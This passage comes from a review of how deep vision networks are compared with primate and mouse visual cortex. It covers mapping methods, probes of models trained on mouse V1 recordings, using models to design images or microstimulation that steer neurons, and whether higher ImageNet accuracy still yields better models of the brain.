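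To find suitable mappings, Thobani and colleagues trained copies of AlexNet from different starting weights and used them to simulate a population of animals. A linear mapping predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The copies agreed much more closely before each layer's activation function, the step that turns a unit's summed input into its response. The researchers therefore reversed this function, applied a linear mapping, and applied the function again. This combined mapping predicted responses better than linear regression and separated different layers better than RSA did.

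The result connects similarity with at least one detail of the computation's steps, because the best mapping depends on how units convert input into output, but it is far from identifying the whole procedure. Fitting such mappings also takes many images; the simulation used 10,000. In real neurons, researchers can only approximate the activation function.

### Probing models fitted to mouse V1

Researchers can test whether good predictions imply similar internal representations by training models directly on mouse recordings. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight such models on V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The models had the same training data and goal, and differed only in the network that processed the video. The researchers then froze each model and trained linear classifiers on its internal activity to identify the orientation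 of a grating, the presence of a faint target or the direction of moving dots.

| Model | Prediction of neurons | Faint targets | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional design | 0.527 | 0.908 | 0.776 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.906 | 0.614 |

These two models predicted neural responses about equally well and carried similar information about faint targets, but one carried much more readable information about orientation. Many V1 neurons respond to orientation, so the difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a model in place of the animal.

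Across the eight models, better predictions correlated with better detection of faint targets (r = 0.88) and better recognition of orientation (r = 0.79). The correlation for motion was weaker and not quite significant. Probes like these could improve the comparison with VGG16 by showing which visual properties a simple readout can recover from both a mouse area and its best-matching layer.

### Using a model to control neurons

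A more demanding test is to use a model to design images that change neural activity in a predicted way. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet50 with a robust version trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations to an image that make a network misclassify it. The two networks predicted the responses of monkey IT neurons to natural photographs almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used each network to create images that should raise or lower activity by specific amounts, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images changed activity precisely as intended, while the ordinary network's images controlled it much less accurately.

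*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a collection of conference abstracts, includes a similar result for adversarially trained networks of two designs. At some sites, the correlation between intended and actual activity was above 0.8. Images from these networks looked more like shapes, while those from other networks looked more like textures.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes a finding from a wider evaluation by Prince, Wang and colleagues that some models could not control neurons with their own images but could still predict which of other models' images would work. For example, suppose feature $a$ drives a neuron, and feature $b$ always accompanies it in photographs. A model that relies only on $b$ predicts the neuron's response to photographs perfectly. If an image designed with this model increases $b$ alone, the neuron does not respond.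 But if another model's images increase both features, the first model correctly predicts that they will drive the neuron.

Confounds affect similarity scores in the same way. Control experiments expose them by separating features that occur together in natural photographs, but these experiments do not show which network is most like the brain overall. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training improved control but not agreement with monkeys on decisions about individual images.

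*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also ran this kind of test in mice, using a model to find the image that should most excite each V1 neuron, along with varied images that should excite it nearly as much. Random alterations of the best image evoked only 55% as much activity as the model's variations, even though their pixels were closer to those of the best image. The model had therefore captured which changes the neuron tolerates. A comparable test of pseudo-depth would use images that change the activity of a middle layer of VGG16 but barely affect its early layers, and check whether a matching mouse area responds to the change.

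*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used models that include the spatial arrangement of neurons to choose where to stimulate higher visual cortex electrically. Stimulating the chosen sites in two macaques significantly changed what they appeared to perceive during a recognition task. This shows that the models' predictions hold for neural activity that affects perception, which passive recordings cannot establish.

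### Do better networks still make better models of vision?

For years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also predicted the responses of primate neurons better, so neuroscientists could hope that progress in AI would keep improving their models. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has stopped. In a public benchmark of macaque IT recordings, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variance in neural responses. Networks with higher accuracy than that predicted the responses less well.

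They found a similar reversal in a second set of IT recordings, and in a comparison with people who had marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognition. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that surpassed human accuracy, predicted IT about as well as a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks rely on features that primates do not use, such as background textures and text labels. Qian and colleagues likewise found a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with monkeys.

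*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Across 594 vision models, ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain had a positive correlation of 0.53. Both findings could be true if similarity rises steeply among weak networks and falls slightly among the strongest, because the overall correlation would still be positive. The paper describes a logarithmic relationship, in which each gain in accuracy brings a smaller gain in similarity. Calculating the correlation separately for networks above 70% accuracy would test whether similarity falls among the strongest networks.

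When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had marked, the networks' predictions of IT neurons improved significantly. They do not conclude that deep networks are the wrong kind of model, and they recommend training on data and tasks closer to an animal's experience. The comparison of MouseNet with VGG16 had already shown that accuracy on ImageNet is a poor predictor of similarity to mouse visual cortex.
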